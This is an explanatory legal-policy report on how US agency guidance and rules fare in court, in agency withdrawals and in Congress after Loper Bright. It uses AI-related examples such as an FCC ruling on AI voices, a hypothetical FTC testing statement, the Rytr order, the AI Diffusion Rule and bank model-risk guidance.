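Some agency interpretations used to bind trial judges because of a separate statute, the Hobbs Act. Under the Act, companies that want to challenge certain orders of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and other agencies must do so in an appeals court within 60 days. Many judges concluded that after the deadline, they had to follow the order in any later lawsuit.

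In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a judge in an enforcement suit must decide independently whether an agency's interpretation of a statute is right, while giving it appropriate respect. Congress can provide otherwise, but the Court held that the Hobbs Act doesn't. A medical practice had sued McKesson, a healthcare company, under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts unsolicited advertisements sent to a "telephone facsimile machine". During the case, the FCC ruled that an online fax service is not such a machine. The trial judge felt bound by that ruling and rejected the claims over faxes received online.

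The decision took away McKesson's protection under a favourable FCC ruling. An AI developer could have the same problem if it relied on an agency's assurance that a statute didn't cover its product, because a judge in a private lawsuit could still decide that the statute did.

*McLaughlin* also affects the FCC's best-known AI interpretation. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The next month, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the 1991 act. Callers who use them generally need the recipient's consent, and people who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call. Making 10,000 illegal calls could therefore cost the caller $5 million, or triple that if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully.

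The FCC made its decision in a declaratory ruling, which is an order and so carries more legal force than the example statement would, but a caller can now ask a trial judge to reject it. The caller might argue that Congress was thinking of machines that play a message, not AI systems that can hold a conversation. But the act covers any "artificial or prerecorded voice", so "artificial" must include something other than a recording. A computer-generated voice fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial", and most judges would probably agree with the FCC.

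A harder case would be a call-centre worker who uses AI to change their accent while they speak. The voice is partly artificial, but a live person is on the line. The FCC's ruling would help much less here, because a judge could agree with it about computer-generated speech and still refuse to extend it to this worker.

An earlier dispute under the same act shows that independent review does not always change the result. In 2003 the FCC let cellphone users join the national do-not-call list as "residential subscribers". Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, reports that three federal trial courts reconsidered this interpretation within months of *Loper Bright* and all sided with cellphone users. The New York judge relied on an independent reading of the statute, the California judge mainly on discretion that Congress had given the FCC, and the Ohio judge found the FCC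 persuasive. Craig wonders whether they would have accepted the same reading as readily if the FCC had adopted it in 2024.

Courts agree less about text messages, which the FCC has long treated as calls. In July 2025, a month after *McLaughlin*, a federal judge in Illinois held that text messages are not "telephone calls" under one part of the act. A federal judge in Oregon held the opposite the same month. A national company can therefore face different readings of the same statute until higher courts settle the question.

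### Ghost guns and net neutrality

Two cases from early 2025 show how differently an old statute can fare when an agency applies it to new technology.

*Bondi v. VanDerStok* concerned kits for making guns at home. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires dealers to have licences, put serial numbers on guns and check buyers' backgrounds. Its definition of a firearm includes a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. In 2022 the ATF, the federal firearms agency, issued a rule applying this definition to some kits and unfinished parts. The Supreme Court voted seven to two to reject the claim that the rule was invalid on its face. Someone had turned one kit into a working gun in 21 minutes without having seen it before. The statute also lists starter guns, which need some work before they can fire a bullet, so Congress evidently didn't require a finished weapon.

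In 2024 the FCC tried to restore net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, by classifying broadband as a "telecommunications service". Under a 1996 statute, the FCC can regulate a telecommunications service much like a telephone company, but it mostly can't regulate an "information service". The Sixth Circuit set the FCC's decision aside on 2 January 2025. It held that broadband is an information service because providers offer a capability for retrieving and using information, which matches Congress's definition. The court didn't need the major questions doctrine to reach this result.

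The ATF had stronger statutory support than the FCC. Its statute covers things that people can readily convert into weapons, and a kit that becomes a gun in 21 minutes is a natural example. The FCC had to fit broadband into one of two definitions written when people dialled into the internet over telephone lines, and the other definition fitted at least as well.

The agencies' histories also differed. The ATF had treated some unfinished gun parts as covered for decades, and the Court counted that practice as evidence of what the statute means. The FCC had changed its classification of broadband three times in under ten years. Under Chevron, an agency could change its position and still get deference, but under Skidmore, inconsistency makes its view less persuasive.

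The form of the lawsuits mattered too. The gun-kit makers challenged the whole rule before the ATF had applied it to them, so the government only had to show that the statute covered some kits, and the Court left harder examples for later. The internet providers challenged a classification covering their entire industry, so once the court decided that broadband belonged in the other category, little of the agency's order could be upheld.

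This comparison favours modest AI guidance. An agency has a good chance in court when it applies an existing ban to a new way of doing the banned thing, as the FCC did with AI-generated voices. Its chances are much worse when it moves an industry into a regulatory system that Congress designed for a different one.

### What lower courts have done so far

Craig's study found that in the first six months after *Loper Bright*, courts that cited the decision ruled against new agency rules in 31 of 37 direct challenges (84%). But courts fully upheld agency orders, including permits and enforcement decisions, in 54 of 76 cases (71%).

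The 84% figure is easy to overinterpret. Several lawsuits could challenge the same rule, so the 37 challenges involved fewer than 37 rules. Craig also thinks courts would have rejected many of these rules anyway. But the difference between rules and orders is probably real, because an order usually applies a statute in a routine way, while a new rule is more likely to apply it in a new way.

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) is a larger count, covering 91 cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Goodwin and Holm work for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group. They found that agencies won 52 cases, or 57%, counting a win whenever the court accepted the agency's interpretation. Outcomes depended heavily on how the court approached the statute.

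| How the court decided | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent settled the question | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| Best reading, using Skidmore factors | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| Best reading, without Skidmore factors | 34 | 19 (56%) |

The table suggests that a finding of discretion helps agencies a great deal and that Skidmore helps them very little. Both may be partly true, but a judge who thinks the agency is wrong has an incentive to call the statute clear, and one who likes the agency's policy may find discretion in it. So an agency can't assume that proving a statute ambiguous would raise its chances from 21% to over 50%. The Skidmore comparison also rests on only 15 cases, and in some of them the court used the Skidmore factors against the agency.

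Goodwin and Holm describe 57% as a significant fall from the rate of over 70% under *Chevron*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group on the other side of the debate, replies in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that *Loper Bright* was supposed to produce such a fall. The Justice Department sees little change. Its data, as reported in Miller & Chevalier's *Lisandra Ortiz Quoted on Skidmore Deference in Law360* (2026), show that the government has won about 60% of challenges since the decision, similar to the earlier trend.

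Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Barnett and Walker found an overall agency win rate of 71%, but they looked only at cases that cited *Chevron*, and a comparison that includes other cases starts from a different number. *Deference Realities* (2026), an analysis of about 500,000 published decisions, warns of many obstacles to drawing simple conclusions about deference from win rates. For example, if agencies responded to *Loper Bright* by publishing only their safest interpretations, they could keep winning 60% of cases while regulating much less.

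Evidence from health law partly supports the view that little has changed. Gluck and colleagues found more than 4,000 citations to *Loper Bright* in court opinions and filings during its first year, but only a few hundred in litigation involving federal health agencies. Most courts that cited it in those cases did so in passing or said it made no difference. The FDA did lose a major case over its authority to regulate laboratory tests, and chose not to appeal.

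These studies show that agencies still win often, but none of them separates guidance from the rules and orders that make up most of the cases. We therefore can't use them to estimate how likely a policy statement on AI is to survive a court challenge.

### The example statement before a judge

Suppose the FTC finalises the example statement and brings a case against a developer that released a model with advanced hacking ability after testing it only in-house. The judge has to decide whether Section 5 covers the release.

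The text of Section 5 gives the FTC a reasonable start because it defines unfairness by its effects on consumers and is not limited to any technology. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), hackers had broken into a hotel chain's computers three times, and the chain argued that weak data security could not be an unfair practice. A federal appeals court disagreed, even though criminals had stolen the data. The court interpreted the statute itself and did not rely on Chevron, so *Loper Bright* does little to weaken the precedent. The FTC would argue that releasing a dangerous model without adequate testing is the same kind of carelessness.

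The developer would reply that when Congress wants testing before a product goes on sale, it says so. Specific statutes require drug and pesticide makers to submit test results, but the FTC Act has no comparable provision on testing software. In the tariff case, all six Justices in the majority gave weight to the fact that Congress had granted the power explicitly in other statutes but not in the one before them.

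A judge could accept parts of both arguments. The statement treats every untested release of such a model as unfair, but the statute requires likely injury and a comparison of costs and benefits. The best reading is probably that skipping outside testing is unfair only in some circumstances. That reading would let the FTC win against a reckless developer, but it wouldn't support the general claim in the statement's first sentence. If a developer sued before enforcement and a court agreed to hear the case, the FTC could argue, as the ATF did in *VanDerStok*, that its interpretation is valid in at least some cases.

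The statement would get little Skidmore weight as written, because it is two sentences long, gives no reasons, and has no history of similar FTC requirements behind it. The agency could earn more weight by holding hearings, publishing evidence that outside testers find dangers developers miss, and explaining how its view follows from its earlier data security cases. Its consistency would still depend on later Commissions. If one withdrew the statement and another restored it, a judge could treat the interpretation much as the Sixth Circuit treated the FCC's changing views on broadband.

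The FTC might also argue that "unfair" gives it discretion, as "reasonable" or "appropriate" would. The general wording of 1914 supports this argument, but Congress removed much of that discretion when it added a specific test in 1994. Congress also authorised the FTC to define particular unfair practices in legislative rules, using the slow special procedure. That is a fairly clear grant of discretion, but a policy statement would bypass the procedure, so the argument would be much stronger for a rule with the same content.

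Courts are more likely to defer to the FTC on facts. If the FTC used its own hearing process and found that outside testing would probably have caught the model's hacking ability, the appeals court would review that finding deferentially. The developer could still argue that the Commission applied the wrong legal test to those facts. *McLaughlin* adds little if the FTC goes to a trial court instead, because FTC policy statements never bound trial judges.

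The developer's most ambitious argument would rest on the major questions doctrine. The developer would argue that the FTC has never required software to be tested before release and is now trying to become the regulator of a hugely important industry. It would also point to the AI bills that Congress has debated but not passed, as the Court in *West Virginia* pointed to climate programmes that Congress had considered but not enacted. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that, under the doctrine and related principles, Congress must pass new legislation before agencies can require government approval for AI models.

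The FTC would answer that its statement doesn't create an approval system, because the developer chooses its own testers, needs no one's permission and can release the model whatever the testers find. It would add that it has applied its unfairness authority to new technologies for decades, so neither the power nor its role is new. Under Sarinsky's reading of the tariff decision, those points should keep the major questions doctrine from applying. But Judge Barker's ruling on the CFPB's manual shows that some judges will demand clear authorization even for a novel reading of "unfair" in an examiner's handbook, and a developer would try to sue in a court like his.

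The FTC's position would be weaker if the agency asked for more. Requiring models to pass a month of testing by government evaluators before release would do far more for safety than the present statement, but it would look much more like the licensing system that Congress has so far declined to create.

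## How guidance is withdrawn or cancelled

Even if guidance survives a court challenge, the agency that published it may withdraw it, sometimes because a new president has ordered a review of the previous administration's policies. Congress may also cancel it under the Congressional Review Act (CRA), a 1996 statute with a fast procedure for overturning agency rules.

An agency can withdraw guidance without notice and comment, so its head can sign a notice that cancels a document the same day. At a commission, though, the members may have to vote first.

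Legislative rules are harder to remove than guidance because an agency normally has to repeal them through notice and comment, the same process it used to make them. This can take years, and opponents can then sue. Repealing a statute requires both chambers of Congress to pass a bill and the president to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

In the ladder example, the agency could withdraw its view about step stools today. It would probably need more than a year to repeal the 300-pound rule, and only Congress could end the ban on unreasonably dangerous ladders. A shop that sold a dangerous step stool after the withdrawal might still be breaking the law, because the withdrawal would not change what the ban covers.

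### The CFPB withdraws 67 documents

On 11 April 2025 Russell Vought, the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, told staff to review all of the Bureau's guidance. On 12 May the Bureau withdrew 67 documents with immediate effect through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). They included three circulars on lenders' and employers' use of algorithms.

The Bureau gave three reasons for withdrawing the documents. It now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the cost of compliance. It was also cutting back enforcement, so it had less need to explain the law. Finally, it decided that no one's reliance on the documents justified keeping them, partly because guidance is widely known to be generally nonbinding. In the Bureau's view, a bank that had spent money following them had little reason to object, because it had never been required to do so.

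The Bureau withdrew the 67 documents without finding that all of them were wrong. It preferred to withdraw them first and continue reviewing them afterward, and it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final." One was an opinion on wage advances that the Bureau had published only that January, when it rescinded a 2020 opinion it considered legally flawed.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates and audits for Congress, classed the Bureau's withdrawal of guidance as a major rule. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) reports that the Bureau did not analyze costs and benefits or ask for public comments. Under the Congressional Review Act (CRA), a major rule cannot take effect until at least 60 days after Congress receives it, but the Senate received this one on 27 October, more than five months after the Bureau had put it into effect. Most courts have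 read the CRA as barring lawsuits over an agency's failure to follow it.

### Hiring software and the 2023 joint statement

The EEOC removed its AI material on job discrimination even less formally. Days after President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Executive Order 14179 directed agencies to review their actions under the revoked order. According to *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), advice to employers from the law firm Cooley, the EEOC took down its documents on how disability law and Title VII apply to hiring software, along with a fact sheet on wearable devices, after Andrea Lucas became acting chair. The Labor Department removed similar material.

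The EEOC removed its explanations of how the law applies to AI within weeks, but the acting chair could not alone revoke the agency's enforcement plan for 2024 to 2028. Changing that plan, which makes discrimination by AI tools a priority, requires a vote by a quorum of commissioners. The National Law Review (2026) found the plan still online in March 2026, more than a year later.

Requiring a commission vote can delay the withdrawal of guidance without preventing it. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to remove policies that "promote gender ideology". The EEOC voted to rescind its formal 2024 guidance on workplace harassment a year later, in January 2026 (James, Param and Blakely, 2026, *EEOC Rescinds 2024 Harassment Guidance Addressing Gender Identity Under Title VII*). Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, objected in the ABA Journal that the commission had not given notice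 or taken comments.

Guidance can also become less reliable without being withdrawn. In April 2023 the heads of the CFPB, the EEOC, the FTC and the Justice Department's civil rights division signed the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, which described how existing law covers such systems. None of the agencies appears to have formally withdrawn it, but all four signatories left office around the change of administration, and two of the agencies removed much of the detailed guidance that supported it. The statement's legal claim is still sound because the statutes haven't changed, but the document is now poor evidence of what the agencies will do.

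Employers also remain responsible for discrimination by their software, as lawyers quoted by Law360 said after the EEOC removed its guidance. One of them added that companies weren't used to such "whiplash" between administrations. Private plaintiffs can still use withdrawn guidance, and the National Consumer Law Center advises lawyers on how to cite the CFPB's withdrawn interpretations in court (NCLC, 2025). A judge may still find the reasoning in those documents persuasive, but under Skidmore the agency's reversal will count against that reasoning.

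### The Rytr order

An enforcement order should be more durable than guidance because it binds a particular company. But an agency can undo its own orders too.

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that could generate product reviews. In December 2024 the FTC approved a consent order, a binding settlement, that banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews. The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review all its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". By the end of the year the FTC, now led by Ferguson, had cancelled the Rytr order in a 2-0 vote.

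The FTC normally has to tell a company why it wants to change an order and allow 30 days for a reply. Rytr agreed to the cancellation of its order and waived that right.

The FTC's reasons for setting aside its Rytr order matter for frontier AI. In the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners objected that the original complaint never alleged that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr. They found no likely injury and noted that almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses. Ferguson had warned in his earlier dissent that the complaint's theory would condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters.

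A developer could make the same argument against the example statement, because a model that can break into computers can also find flaws for owners to fix. The statement's defenders could answer that the objection is to skipping outside tests, not to the model itself, and that the Hugging Face intrusion shows real harm. Even so, the commissioners who cancelled the Rytr order would probably not publish the statement.

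### Cancellation by Congress

Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both chambers of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove the rule using special procedures. Disapproval needs a majority in each chamber and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* explains that a disapproved rule has no force, and that the agency may not issue a substantially similar one unless a later statute allows it.

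The Congressional Review Act defines "rule" broadly enough to include most guidance, but agencies often don't submit their guidance to Congress. A member of Congress can then ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether a document is a rule under the Act. If GAO concludes that it is, Congress treats the publication of that opinion in the Congressional Record as the missing submission (Brannon and Carey 2024, *The Congressional Review Act*). Guidance that an agency never submitted can therefore stay open to cancellation for years. Congress first cancelled an agency action this way in 2018.

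In May 2026 Senate Democrats tried to use the CRA to restore guidance the CFPB had withdrawn. The act lets senators in the minority force votes, and the Democrats had 20 resolutions ready, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The Senate rejected three, including one on overdraft fees that failed 47 to 53, and Republicans blocked the others (Sweet, 2026, in *Senate Republicans block Democrats’ effort to reverse several Trump-era CFPB changes*). The resolutions had little chance of becoming law, because the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) had said the president's advisers would recommend a veto.

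The CRA is most useful when a new president and Congress both want to cancel what the last administration did. Sweet notes that Republicans overturned more than a dozen Obama-era rules during President Trump's first term, and Democrats overturned several Trump-era policies in 2021.

Cancellation by Congress is also more lasting than withdrawal by an agency. If Congress cancelled the example statement, a later FTC could not reissue it in substantially the same form without a new statute. The FTC could probably still sue a developer for an untested release, because cancelling the statement under the CRA would leave Section 5 unchanged.

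### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department published a legislative rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It required licenses to export advanced AI chips and, under a new control, the weights of the most advanced AI models. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

On 13 May, two days before the deadline, Commerce issued a press release calling the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It said it had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and planned to rescind and replace it. But the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of regulations in force, and a year later the law firm Pillsbury warned clients that it was still legally in effect. A company that exported covered chips without a required license would have been violating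 the rule, even though Commerce had publicly promised not to enforce it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, which treated the announcement as two actions. The planned rescission was only the start of a process, so Congress had nothing to review yet. The decision not to enforce the rule was complete, and GAO concluded that this decision was itself a rule under the Act.

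GAO started from the APA's definition of a rule, which covers an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. The non-enforcement policy applied to everyone the AI Diffusion Rule covered and changed how Commerce would act from then on.

GAO then considered the CRA's three exceptions. The first two didn't apply, because the policy didn't concern one named company or internal management. The third covers agency procedures that don't substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. Commerce argued that it had only told its staff how to use their discretion.

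GAO had accepted similar arguments before. In 2018 it decided that a Justice Department memo on prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally was exempt because it left the immigration laws unchanged. In 2024 it exempted a policy that delayed the penalties for missed student-loan payments because borrowers still owed the money. By contrast, Commerce had suspended an entire set of licensing duties with no end date. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which GAO took as evidence that the policy substantially affected outsiders.

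Commerce also cited the Soundboard case, in which the D.C. Circuit refused to review an FTC staff letter because it was not final agency action. GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when a private party may sue, whereas the CRA concerns when Congress may review a rule. GAO does not require the legal consequences that courts look for, but it does require the agency to have made up its mind, so draft guidance still open for comment doesn't count.

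GAO's approach makes sense given the purpose of the CRA. If Congress could review only what a court can, an agency could avoid both kinds of review by drafting its guidance carefully. GAO would probably still consider the EPA's stream guidance, which the D.C. Circuit refused to review, a rule.

GAO's decision gave Congress a way to vote on non-enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule, but President Trump could have vetoed any measure Congress passed. The decision did not cancel the press release or require Commerce to enforce the rule. In July GAO reached the same conclusion about an FCC order on cybersecurity (*Federal Communications Commission*, 2026).

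Commerce formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 through an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). The interim rule took effect on 19 November, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It restored earlier license requirements for advanced chips, extended them to five more countries, and added controls on data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

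Commerce formally repealed the rule 18 months after the press release. It could probably have done so sooner, since Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the APA's procedures, but it had less reason to hurry once it had stopped enforcing the rule.

A binding rule isn't always much safer from cancellation than guidance. The AI Diffusion Rule had gone through the formal steps that guidance avoids, but a press release still kept it from ever working as intended. A slow repeal procedure protects a rule better when states or private plaintiffs can also enforce it, because a federal agency can't stop them by announcing that it won't enforce the rule itself.

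### The president's control over guidance

Presidents can also limit how agencies use guidance. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies not to use guidance to create new obligations for the public (Executive Order 13891). President Biden revoked that order in 2021, but when the CFPB withdrew its guidance documents in 2025, it still cited the order's principles, along with a new deregulation order, Executive Order 14219.

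The Justice Department has likewise gone back and forth on limits to its guidance, which have been as easy to reverse as guidance itself. In 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions barred the department from issuing guidance that purports to create obligations. In a 2018 memo, Associate Attorney General Rachel Brand told its lawyers in civil enforcement cases not to use a company's failure to follow guidance as proof that it had broken the law. Attorney General Merrick Garland lifted these restrictions in 2021, and Attorney General Pam Bondi restored the Sessions prohibition in February 2025.

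Under Executive Order 14215, also issued in February 2025, the president and the attorney general provide the authoritative interpretation of law for the executive branch, including independent agencies such as the FTC. If they read Section 5 differently from the FTC, the order requires the FTC to follow their reading.

FTC commissioners used to have some protection from this pressure because the president could remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter anyway, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in his favour. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so its members must answer to the president.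 The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld their protection.

Before this decision, a president who disliked the example statement might have had to wait for vacancies before a majority would withdraw it. Now the president can dismiss commissioners who refuse to withdraw it. On the same day, the Court upheld similar protection from dismissal for the Federal Reserve's governors, so a president has less control over the Fed's guidance to banks.

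Congress could make sudden reversals of guidance harder. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote, which on a balanced commission could mean that at least one member of the minority party has to agree. A supermajority requirement would protect existing guidance but also make new guidance harder to issue.

### When easy revision is useful

Guidance is easy to change, which is sometimes an advantage. Suppose the FTC defined "advanced hacking ability" as a certain score on a benchmark, and a year later models that anyone could download reached it. If the threshold were in guidance, the FTC could raise it in a day. Changing a legislative rule might take years, during which developers would keep paying for tests of models that no longer added much danger. Tim Wu makes this argument for regulating new industries informally.

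Guidance can keep up with technology only if an agency's leaders want to revise it, and most of the 2025 withdrawals were not technical updates. The CFPB withdrew its circulars on algorithms before finishing its review, and didn't say they had become technically outdated. The EEOC removed its explanations of how discrimination law applies to hiring software, although the law still applied.

Companies also need to know how long a policy will last. A developer might pay for a few outside tests because of an FTC statement, but it would think harder about building a permanent testing programme if the next president might end the policy. Congress could partly avoid this problem by requiring testing by statute and letting an agency adjust the technical threshold.

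### Undoing the example statement

The FTC could withdraw the example statement the same day a majority of commissioners voted to. Two votes were enough to cancel the Rytr order. The agency would not have to take comments, and judging by the CFPB's notice, it would need only a short explanation of why developers' reliance on the statement didn't matter. The CRA would require the FTC to send the withdrawal to Congress first, but the CFPB skipped that step for months with little consequence. The CFPB reviewed and withdrew 67 documents in a month, so a new president could probably have one two-sentence statement withdrawn within weeks.

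Developers that had paid for outside tests would have little chance of getting a court to reverse the FTC's decision to cancel its nonbinding statement. The FTC would argue that the cancellation has no legal consequences, so there is no final agency action to review. If the Commission had already obtained consent orders based on the statement, it could cancel those too, and the companies bound by them would probably be glad to agree.

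The FTC would need longer to repeal a legislative rule requiring outside testing than to withdraw the statement, because repeal would require the same slow special procedure as making the rule. But the agency could stop enforcing the rule as quickly as it could withdraw the statement.

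## The record in finance

Banks follow guidance about as closely as any American industry, and their regulators have published guidance on statistical models since at least 1997. Finance is therefore the closest thing to a long trial of overseeing AI through guidance. Three federal agencies supervise most banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises other state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks.

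### Examiners inside the bank

Teams of examiners work year-round at the largest banks and can read loan files, board minutes and internal risk reports without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. The Fed needed no new rule to ask Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks how they valued private-credit loans, which come from investment funds and other nonbank lenders. *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that these inquiries were under way in October 2026.

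Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5. A poor rating raises what the bank pays for deposit insurance and can stop it from buying a competitor or opening branches. When examiners find a particular problem, they can send the bank a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a confidential notice of what its managers should fix. An MRA isn't an order, but the think tank American Action Forum says that such informal notices "often operate as de facto mandates".

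Banks take MRAs seriously because section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets regulators act against an "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase Congress never defined. In 1966 John Horne, who then regulated savings and loan associations, told Congress that the phrase covered conduct contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that could lead to abnormal losses. Some courts have used that description since.

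OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) lists what the agencies can do about an unsafe or unsound practice. They can order a bank to stop the practice, or not to start it if the bank is "about to engage" in it. In urgent cases, the order can take effect before the proceedings finish. They can fine a bank for each day of reckless conduct that forms a pattern or causes more than a minimal loss. The FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance, which would put most banks out of business.

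Guidance for banks usually describes what regulators consider prudent. A bank doesn't break the law merely by departing from it, but its examiner may conclude that the practice is unsafe, and the statute covers unsafe practices.

Banks don't always do what examiners ask, though. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had noticed many of its weaknesses but hadn't made it fix them in time.

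### The model risk guidance of 2011

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, price investments and estimate how much they could lose. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on the risk that a model is wrong or that someone uses it for the wrong purpose. People in banking usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Fed's letter. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

Under SR 11-7, a bank was supposed to keep an inventory of its models, recording each one's purpose and whether anyone had checked it. People who had not built a model were to validate it by examining its design, monitoring it in use and comparing its predictions with what happened. The regulators also wanted "effective challenge", meaning review by people with enough expertise to find faults and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed.

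Suppose a lending model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default, and a year later 4% have. The bank should notice the gap and find out whether the economy changed or the model was bad from the start. If the model's reviewers think the bank should stop using it, a manager whose bonus depends on new loans shouldn't be able to overrule them. A bank that bought the model from a software company was supposed to ask the seller for evidence of testing and then check the model on its own customers.

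SR 11-7 didn't prevent every modelling disaster. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades. The bank's own investigation found that it had approved a new risk model in a hurry, and that a spreadsheet behind the model divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the trades look less risky than they were. Independent validation is meant to catch such errors, but JPMorgan's model review group missed this one.

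The guidance came to cover machine learning without any change to its text because it defined models by their function, which was turning data into quantitative estimates using statistical, economic or similar methods. A neural network that estimates an applicant's chance of default fits that description as well as an older scoring formula does. In a 2018 speech, the Fed governor Lael Brainard pointed banks to SR 11-7 for their use of AI, and the OCC discussed AI in a 2021 handbook for examiners. American banks therefore had a working set of expectations for AI models for well over a decade without a vote by any legislature.

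Complying with the guidance was also expensive. Banks complained that they had to build multi-stage bureaucracies to validate models that had little effect on their finances. In 2025 the OCC told small banks that the guidance did not require them to validate models every year. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old guidance.

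The new guidance still calls for validation, monitoring and clear responsibility for models, but the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that failing to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism". If examiners keep to that, they won't issue a bank an MRA (matter requiring attention) just because it ignores the guidance, but they could still object to a model that endangers the bank.

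The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the new guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". They treated the speed of change as a reason to wait, although supporters of guidance usually cite it as a reason to prefer guidance to legislative rules. The agencies said they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. According to the consulting firm Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance still covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. It therefore applies to a neural network that scores a loan application, but not to a language-model agent that reads the application and writes to the customer.

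### Leveraged lending, a measured case

Researchers can rarely measure the effects of guidance, but they have done so for leveraged loans. These are large loans to companies that already owe a lot relative to their earnings, often because an investment firm is borrowing to buy the company. In March 2013 the three bank regulators published guidance on these loans, replacing a 2001 version.

The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* is best known for stating that debt above six times a company's yearly earnings (before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) "raises concerns for most industries". A company that earns $100 million a year and would owe $650 million after a buyout is at 6.5 times, so a bank arranging the loan could expect questions from regulators. The regulators also warned that weak risk management in leveraged lending could contribute to a finding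 of unsafe and unsound practices, which connected the guidance to their Section 8 powers.

Banks did not fully conform at first. According to LSTA, the loan market's trade association, "publicized punishments" in 2014 persuaded bankers that they probably should follow the guidance more strictly. That November, the regulators wrote in an FAQ that six times earnings was not a "bright line" test, as Mondaq's *Update on Leveraged Lending Guidance* (2014) reported.

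The change in lending came after those answers. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after regulators clarified it. *Prudential Policies and Their Impact on Credit in the United States* found that regulated banks' share of new term loans to riskier companies also fell notably after the 2014 answers.

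The answers had softened the wording of the guidance, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain why banks cut back. More likely, banks believed by late 2014 that their examiners would act on the guidance. The clarification and the pressure from examiners came too close together for the timing to separate their effects. But the most closely supervised banks changed the most, which suggests that supervision caused much of the change.

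Kim and colleagues found that leveraged lending moved to nonbanks, such as investment funds, which the guidance didn't cover. They did not find that the nonbanks had laxer lending standards. But the nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new lending, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks indirectly.

In 2017 Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the leveraged lending guidance was a rule that Congress could review. The regulators argued that it wasn't, because it created no binding standards. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017), GAO agreed that the guidance was a nonbinding policy statement but concluded that policy statements are rules under the Act. The regulators never submitted the guidance to Congress, and it stayed in place for another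 eight years.

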